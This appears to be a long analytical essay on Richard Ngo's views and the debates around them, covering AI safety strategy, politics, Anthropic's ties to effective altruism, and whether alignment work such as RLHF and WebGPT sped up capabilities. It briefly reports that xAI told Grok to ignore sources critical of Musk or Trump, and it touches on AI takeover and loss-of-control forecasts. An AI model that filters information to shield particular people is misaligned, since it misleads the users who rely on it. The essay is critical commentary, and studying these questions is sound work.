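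Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. He objected to treating the community as a single power base, because Lightcone tries to build neutral institutions and the largest effective altruist funder wouldn't give it money. Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that Episcopalians have nothing to do with Baptists. He agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the movement, but thought outsiders would barely notice the difference.

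Ngo's main example of a backlash was the accelerationists. He argued that hostility to open-source AI was perhaps the biggest reason they had grown from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organized political force. As evidence, he cited flags daring the government to "come and take" their GPUs, the chips that run AI, and libertarians who had moved toward the accelerationists because of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. A commenter replied that accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible, so any serious regulation would have set them against AI safety. Both examples are reactions to regulation, so they fit the commenter's explanation at least as well as Ngo's.

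A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero for a related reason. The reviewer thought American voters are so sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will polarize them unless the electoral system changes. If so, a more cooperative movement would still face much of the hostility that Ngo hoped to avoid.

### The third wave

Ngo returned to the subject in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, shortly before the November 2024 US election. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo (2025) divided the history of effective altruism and AI safety into three waves and matched each to an ethical outlook.

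The first wave, *orientation*, ran from about 2005 to 2013, when people worked out their picture of the world on blogs and at research institutes. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, suited them because it encouraged them to look for huge problems that everyone else had missed. In the second wave, *mobilization*, they founded organizations and bet on a few enormous successes. That work brings many chances to lie or manipulate, so they needed deontology, which holds people to rules such as not lying. Ngo's extreme example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to effective altruist causes and went to prison for fraud.

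The third wave is influence at scale, and Ngo dates it by events such as FTX's collapse, the launch of ChatGPT and the creation of government AI safety institutes. A startup that fails just goes bust, but a bad law can hurt a whole country, so aiming for a big effect is no longer enough. Politics also has few clear rules, so someone can do a lot of damage without breaking any. Ngo therefore recommended virtue ethics, which starts from character. He wanted people who do the right things for the right reasons, and he didn't want anyone driven by guilt or a sense of heroic responsibility in charge of sensitive decisions. He thought this was compatible with consequentialism, because at this scale only virtue leads to good consequences.

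Ngo warned that AI safety could go wrong in ways similar to environmentalism. He said environmentalists "caused climate change" by blocking nuclear power. He also blamed them for obstructing clean energy projects, geoengineering and golden rice, a crop engineered to provide vitamin A, though he credited them with channeling money into solar power. In AI safety, limits on open-source models might slow research into how networks work, badly written rules might hinder safety techniques, and centralized control of AI might make an AI takeover easier.

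One commenter replied that fossil fuel companies were already causing climate change, and another that environmentalists had greatly reduced air and water pollution. Ngo admitted that the word "caused" was sloppy and that pushing the example so hard in a talk about AI had probably hurt his own case. He still thought the failures showed a broken movement rather than a series of accidents.

Raymond Arnold, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, agreed with much of the talk but thought that "be virtuous" doesn't tell people what to do. He wrote that it matters which virtues people have, and that environmentalists had lacked some particular ones, even though many of them surely believed they were doing the right thing for the right reasons. Ngo didn't answer Arnold in the comments, though he had called for truth-seeking in the talk. In a later comment elsewhere, Ngo suggested following cooperative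 instincts such as honesty even without a model of where they lead, much as people trust their disgust at certain foods without knowing why it evolved. This gives a campaigner some guidance, such as not exaggerating a risk to win a vote. It helps much less in deciding whether a law is a good idea, since an honest opponent of nuclear power could still have been wrong about it.

### Anarchy or concentrated power

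In the second half of the talk, Ngo explained current politics through two forces. Technology lets talented people achieve far more than they used to, and bureaucracy keeps growing. He thought each force produces its own fear about AI. People troubled by the growing power of individuals imagine anarchy, in which a small group uses AI to build a bioweapon, and want central control. People troubled by bureaucracy imagine a few officials or companies using AI to shape what a whole country hears, and want to spread control widely. Ngo associated central control with Democrats and East Coast elites, and decentralization with Republicans and West Coast elites. He leaned toward the Republican side but thought both fears were reasonable, and worried that AI safety would split along party lines. His model for a compromise was the US Constitution, which guards against both dangers with checks and balances.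 He didn't think an agency with a veto over new AI systems would be enough.

A commenter pointed out that the left also worries about concentrated power, as its campaigns to break up technology companies show. Ngo agreed about corporate power but expected government insiders to find it hard to oppose the growth of the state.

Elon Musk was Ngo's leading example of someone who wants to decentralize AI. Ngo said Musk wanted his company, xAI, to build a "maximally truth-seeking AI." A commenter cited news reports that xAI had told its chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed a new employee. Ngo replied that blaming Musk personally was an inference, not the "literal written evidence" of censorship that the commenter had promised. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied half-jokingly that the articles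 were evidence and that somebody had written them. Habryka offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly enact and endorse censorship of criticism of himself or the Trump administration.

Ngo agreed with Habryka. He said he had described Musk's platform without separating it from Musk's motives, and guessed that Musk's desire for power would outweigh a sincere belief in decentralization. This weakens the talk's picture of two principled camps, because Ngo expected the best-known member of one camp to abandon its principle once he could take control.

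### Did regulation hold Europe back?

As evidence of what bureaucracy costs, Ngo showed a graph in which the US economy had grown twice as fast as Europe's over 20 years, and said the reason was basically regulation. A commenter read the graph as showing growth of about 55% in the US and 35% in the EU between 2000 and 2022. Over the same years the population grew by about 20% in the US and 5% in the EU. Output per person therefore grew by:

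US: 1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29

EU: 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29

That is 29% in both. On these figures, population explains almost the whole difference, and Ngo's claim fails in the form he gave it.

A narrower version of the claim might hold, because Americans still produce more per hour than Europeans. Another commenter cited Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which attributes 72% of the gap in output per person to productivity. The sources that commenters compared put EU productivity at about 82% of the American level today, but their figures for the 1990s are either 74% or 95%, so Europe has either gained ground or fallen further behind. Much of the difference comes from how the sources handle prices. Some series value old output at later prices, and because computer chips have become so much cheaper, those series assign very little value to the chips America made in the 1990s.

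Even a widening gap wouldn't show that regulation caused it. Germany, France and the Nordic countries have some of Europe's strongest labor protections and produce about as much per hour as the US, while southern and eastern Europe lower the European average. One French analysis traces France's lag to industries that make or heavily use information technology. This fits Ngo's complaint that Europe makes it hard to found startups, but it concerns only one part of the economy.

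### Elites, nationalism and Anthropic

When a reader wondered whether the talk's right-wing framing was a pose, Ngo answered that he was right-wing "in the MAGA sense not just the libertarian sense." His 2025 posts on X showed this. According to the copies on SuperX, he suggested in a post on 18 June, which had about 469,000 views, that people will come to see mass migration as worse for Europe than the Second World War. He argued that Europe recovered quickly from the war because each country stayed "high-trust and homogeneous", whereas nobody can simply rebuild after a society splits along ethnic and religious lines.

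Trust plausibly takes longer to rebuild than factories, but the post gives no evidence of how much trust migration has destroyed. The Second World War also killed tens of millions of people in Europe, and it made some countries homogeneous. Minorities made up about a third of Poland's population before the war, but the Holocaust, new borders and the expulsion of Germans left the country almost entirely Polish.

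On 8 September Ngo posted a "rough, best-guess story" of how the West became dysfunctional. After the war, a taboo on ethnic nationalism spread to discussion of race differences and IQ, until people forgot that some of what they couldn't say was, in Ngo's view, true. Meanwhile, expanding governments created a class of managers who believed their intelligence entitled them to impose their ideology. These elites gain status by holding beliefs that require sacrifice, and since absurd beliefs require the most, their ideology drifts toward the opposite of their stated values. All this eroded virtue, which Ngo thinks spreads when people of integrity reward integrity in others. Technology makes these problems more serious because it lets a handful of people control news feeds or the values of AIs.

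Ngo's example of the damage done by the taboo is the loss of IQ tests in hiring, but American history points to a different cause, segregation at home. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. It began requiring tests for better jobs on the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could still use tests, but any test that screened out far more Black applicants had to measure the ability to do the job.

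By May 2026 Ngo had also disengaged from effective altruism, the elite he knew best, and doubted both its AI safety work and its original spirit. That month he started a discussion on X about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and he returned to the subject in a comment. He described Anthropic as implicitly the cultural, financial and leadership center of effective altruism, and thought the rest of the movement might end up mainly as the company's recruiting pipeline. He considered this mostly bad, and a reason not to judge student groups by how many members they place in jobs.

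Ngo relied partly on Habryka, who had estimated that more than half of the movement's AI safety talent worked at Anthropic. Habryka said he had counted people in spreadsheets, but the figure depends on how he weighted each person's talent. A skeptic doubted that it held for non-technical staff, and another critic thought Anthropic's leaders held very different views from most effective altruists working on AI safety. The company also plays down its connection to the movement. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* quotes a *Wired* article in which the company's president, Daniela Amodei, calls effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term." The article adds that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's most conspicuous philanthropies and joined Anthropic in January 2025. These ties support Ngo's point about where the movement's people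 and money are, but they don't show that the company directs the movement or takes direction from it.

### A second curriculum

In October 2025 Ngo released another course, *21st Century Civilization curriculum* (Ngo, 2025), with 11 weeks of readings he chose with Samo Burja, who writes about why institutions decay. Unlike the alignment course, which dealt with a technical problem, it is about why Western countries can no longer build quickly, keep cities safe or run competent bureaucracies. It doesn't try to give detailed strategies for fixing this. The readings cover the managerial state, the psychology of elites, and industry and money. AI comes up only in week 10, on technology, and the last week is about reviving virtue. Ngo made the course harder than he was inclined to, a lesson he took from the first one. He doubted that it went deep enough to persuade people who strongly disagreed,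 but hoped they would see a coherent worldview in it.

A commenter on the *21st Century Civilization curriculum* thought it started from the wrong problems, because ordinary people worry more about losing their jobs or homes than about slow construction. The commenter blamed these threats on exploitation by elites. Ngo replied that they would be much less frightening if overregulation hadn't damaged the labor and housing markets, and that much of the harm elites do, as in American healthcare, destroys money without enriching anyone. The commenter answered that people had the same fears in England in the early 1800s and Turkey in the 1920s, which modern overregulation can't explain, and that even a healthy market can favor employers and landlords. The commenter wanted to strengthen ordinary people's side soon, because AI could make the elites' advantage permanent.

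## 2026: the case against the AI safety community

Ngo's criticism of the AI safety community hardened in 2026. In May he called the field of AI safety partly "fake". On 18 June he posted on X about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. The post, which had about 102,000 views within a day, used the image of Tolkien's "one ring", which gives its owner power over everyone else. Ngo argued that people who think the future depends on who controls recursive self-improvement can't imagine any plan except seizing that control. He conceded that AI will become extremely capable, but thought that forecasts of AGI arriving soon rest on a vague idea of AGI. If he is right, the community has more time than it thinks to find another plan.

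Some people who take recursive self-improvement seriously already have another plan, which is to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI campaigns for this, and one of its volunteers told Ngo in the comments on *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) that the group had always asked for international limits on computing power. Ngo admires the group, but he can easily imagine politicians passing a "pause" that in practice gave control of AI to one party, the president's favorite company or the military. That risk is a good reason to worry about how a treaty is written, but it doesn't show that the treaty's supporters are trying to seize control.

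### How alignment research sped up AI

Ngo published that essay in August, as the second in a planned series of five on the past decade of alignment research. He thinks the community planned to advance alignment faster than *capabilities*, meaning what AI can do, and argues that the community instead became one of the biggest forces pushing capabilities forward. He calls this *pessimization*, the tendency of a person or movement to produce the opposite of its stated goal. He means only that the community pushed in the wrong direction, not that it achieved the worst possible result. He isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who pessimize shouldn't be trusted with great power.

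People often get there by what Ngo calls *jumping down the slippery slope*. They decide an outcome is inevitable, conclude contributing to it does little harm, and end up bringing it about faster. His main example is the email in which Sam Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A commenter thought Altman had simply seen a chance to gain power, in which case the email shows no error of reasoning.

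Another example fits better. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, gave OpenAI $30 million. Donors had pledged OpenAI $1 billion, so this looked like a marginal 3%. But Ngo cites a report that only $133 million in donations ever arrived, which makes the real share:

30 / 133 ≈ 23%

Ngo calls the culture that allowed this *pragmatic alignment*. Its members justified research by its expected consequences, and almost never called out people who misused such arguments. The future could go in so many ways that nearly any project helps in some of them, and a researcher who wants the job or the prestige can focus on those. Ngo thinks colleagues failed to object because they were too afraid of criticizing powerful people and too ready to assume good faith.

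Ngo's main evidence is the history of RLHF. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a form of *scalable oversight*, a way for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. In Irving's version, two AIs debate in front of a human judge. The three saw RLHF as a first step, but Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. He thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this internally, but can't find any public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there.

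By 2021 John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. According to *What just happened?*, Schulman presented this as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined the project. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

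Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and on private conversations. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team backs up one part of it and remembers telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was a bad one.

Much the same happened at the other leading companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, built a predecessor of Claude as a "laboratory for alignment", though Ngo credits it for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Some people at DeepMind had argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Ngo finds it telling that alignment researchers then added reinforcement learning to language models.

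Ngo guesses that the ChatGPT team expected someone else to launch a chatbot if they didn't. But the most likely candidate was another group of alignment researchers reasoning the same way.

Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige, and he says he did no better than Christiano at criticizing the company. While writing *What just happened?*, he found that he had once strongly downvoted a post about the community's silence on AGI companies, apparently because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He was "viscerally horrified" to see how sycophantic he had been.

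### Christiano's defense of RLHF

Christiano has defended his work on RLHF, partly by arguing that it mattered little to ChatGPT's impact. He thinks the impact would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies by citing a result from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

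Ngo says OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good examples, but this seems to be a mistake. In the InstructGPT paper, the larger model was ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training, so the result doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from the effect of good examples. The paper did find that raters preferred RLHF models to example-trained models of the same size, which supports a weaker form of Ngo's point.

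Beth Barnes, who founded METR, objected separately that OpenAI had trained the model to please its labelers, so their preference for it probably overstated the gain. Ngo came to accept that this might shrink the figure a lot. He then made a narrower complaint, that Christiano had published a striking result about RLHF and then left it out of his account of RLHF's effects.

Commenters also pointed out that Yudkowsky had liked a follow-up RLHF paper because its researchers had measured how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. This surprised Ngo, who said it moved him a bit toward seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

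### The overhang dispute

Altman and Christiano both defended faster progress by appealing to an *overhang*, unused capacity that could let AI advance suddenly once someone exploits it. If chips accumulate while nobody builds powerful AI, whoever finally builds it can use all of them at once, and everyone else has little time to react. On this view, it is safer to build AI early and use up the spare capacity gradually. Christiano similarly thought that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and then to faster and more abrupt change when they found out.

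Ngo replies that doing something earlier usually lets people do more of it later. Christiano himself had argued that recursive self-improvement would ramp up gradually, which implies that early progress compounds. An overhang argument works only if some other input stays scarce and holds progress back. But people in AI safety used such arguments to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, and in each case assumed that the bottleneck lay elsewhere. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps" because the limiting factor is always assumed to be whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet.

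Chips were the best remaining candidate, but success brought in money to make more of them. *What just happened?* cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Altman had told Ngo in person that faster progress on algorithms would ease the overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. The two positions conflict, but this doesn't prove Altman never believed the first.

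A commenter thought Ngo had answered the wrong argument. Defenders of the overhang argument accept that early work brings powerful AI sooner, but claim that AI will then improve more slowly *once it is nearly dangerous*, which is when alignment research and political action are easiest.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI becomes dangerous when the number of chips times the efficiency of the software reaches 100. If early research has raised efficiency to 10, this happens with 10 chips. If research starts late and efficiency is only 2, it happens with 50 chips. The danger comes later in the second case, but researchers can then quickly find the improvements they skipped. Raising efficiency from 2 to 10 takes the total from 100 to 500 without any new chips.

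Ngo's point about compounding doesn't refute this version of the argument. His point about money is a stronger objection, because this version assumes that the supply of chips would grow at roughly the same rate either way. The commenter admitted that impressive demonstrations of AI could undermine the argument by attracting investment. Another commenter thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, since the most explosive progress now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in spending on chips.

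Many people in AI safety have also begun to take seriously a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress explodes without new hardware. Ngo doesn't expect one, but he thinks anyone who does should regret having sped up software to use up spare chips, since this brought the singularity closer. The defenders reply that even a software-only singularity would run more slowly on fewer chips.

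### Did the community make things worse?

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote one of the longest replies to *What just happened?*. He would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, so he agreed that he should change course if those choices had done harm. But he wasn't convinced that they had. He thinks almost any progress on alignment will also make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also listed ways in which today's AIs could be worse. They could cause far more havoc, hide their reasoning completely, or be useless at tasks where nobody can easily check the answer.

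Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck and said he couldn't reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. That is a problem for his charge of pessimization, which is a claim about effects. One commenter thought the natural comparison was a world where the community had never existed, in which alignment would probably be further behind at today's level of capability. Another compared the community's actual record with the obvious alternative of refusing to do capabilities work, which might have left many of Anthropic's staff free to work on alignment. The charge looks much stronger on the second comparison.

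The imbalance may also have arisen simply because capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and because talking about the importance of AGI was bound to attract people who wanted to build it. If so, perhaps no realistic strategy would have done much better. This objection does less to weaken Ngo's evidence about motives. If people called WebGPT alignment work mainly because they wanted to build it, that reflects badly on their judgment whether or not someone else would have built ChatGPT.

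Ngo contrasts all this with the early rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, whom he credits with unusual intellectual clarity. Wei Dai objected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had itself planned to build a self-improving AI, with a small team and possibly a single philosopher. Dai thinks this suggests that people are bad at strategy in general, and that the trouble didn't start with money and prestige. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents mathematically and getting stuck there did little damage. This is a fair defense of the plan's results, but it doesn't show that the thinking behind the plan was clear.

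Ngo now recommends and does this kind of mathematical research, known as *agent foundations*, which includes his work on coalitional agency. A contributor to some of its early results on cooperation between programs called it an extremely fun field without much connection to the AIs that companies are building. Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence has simple laws. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton or life before Darwin.

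A harder objection is that deep theories are useful to everyone, so if agent foundations succeeds, it could speed up capabilities more than any engineering project has. Ngo admitted "a deep gap" in his argument here. He has intuitions about why the research would help alignment more than capabilities, but until he can defend them, his preferred work faces the same doubt as the work he criticizes.

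### New norms, or money and politics?

At the end of *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes norms for the field. He wants people to distrust arguments about marginal impact as they would distrust an investor who promises to ride a bubble and sell before it bursts. He also wants them to choose as if they were deciding for many people besides themselves, which would make them less likely to join an unethical company to limit its harm. Finally, he wants them to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit when events disprove those beliefs.

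Finally, they should sometimes give up money, prestige or power. Ngo originally contrasted people who had done so with Amodei, who he said wouldn't hold back even a paper on how predictably models improve with scale. He retracted the claim after commenters produced evidence that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months.

Choosing on behalf of many people can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If everyone who worries about AI risk left the companies, people who don't worry about it would build AGI.

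Jan Kulveit, whose group in Prague studies systems made of many agents, pointed out that nobody gets credit for such restraint. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, and chose not to publish them. Without that credit, it then struggled to keep people and get funding. Ngo's leading example of integrity is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and warned the public about it. Kulveit argued that a more farsighted Kokotajlo would never have joined, and that few people would then have noticed him. Ngo agreed that his own money and prestige came partly from OpenAI. He still thinks that a small group that rewards restraint could become influential, as the early rationalists did.

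Another critic thought community norms would have little effect on an industry of this size. The critic wanted safety researchers to work with regulators and insurers, and to learn from people who had managed catastrophic risks in nuclear power and biotechnology. The critic thought even a flawed regulator has more influence than a better-behaved community of bloggers. The critic is probably right about influence, but regulators have to get technical advice from somebody, and they would still need the honesty Ngo is asking for.

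### Forecasts and automation in autumn 2026

Ngo advises people to panic less about short timelines, but evidence from the autumn makes that advice harder to follow. In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts. Its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These thresholds are fairly specific, so Ngo's complaint that the idea of AGI is vague applies less to them. But the forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up a single company's research.

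OpenAI published figures of its own that month. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models. Doubling in seven months is fast, but the tasks were short and people chose which ones to hand over. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether AI could run a research program, or whether progress could explode without more chips.

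In September, Christiano (2026) took up that last question in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in several months to several years. Better algorithms would then produce more and better AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms again. He calls the evidence very uncertain, but thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and limits on computing power. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Even if Ngo is right that a software-only singularity is unlikely, he could still have good reason to prepare for one.

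The statement is also relevant to Ngo's norms, because Christiano was returning to OpenAI, which Ngo had faulted him for not criticizing. This time Christiano said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior they can verify, and he gave numbers, so readers can see whether he later changes his mind. But he did not say what would lead him to resign.
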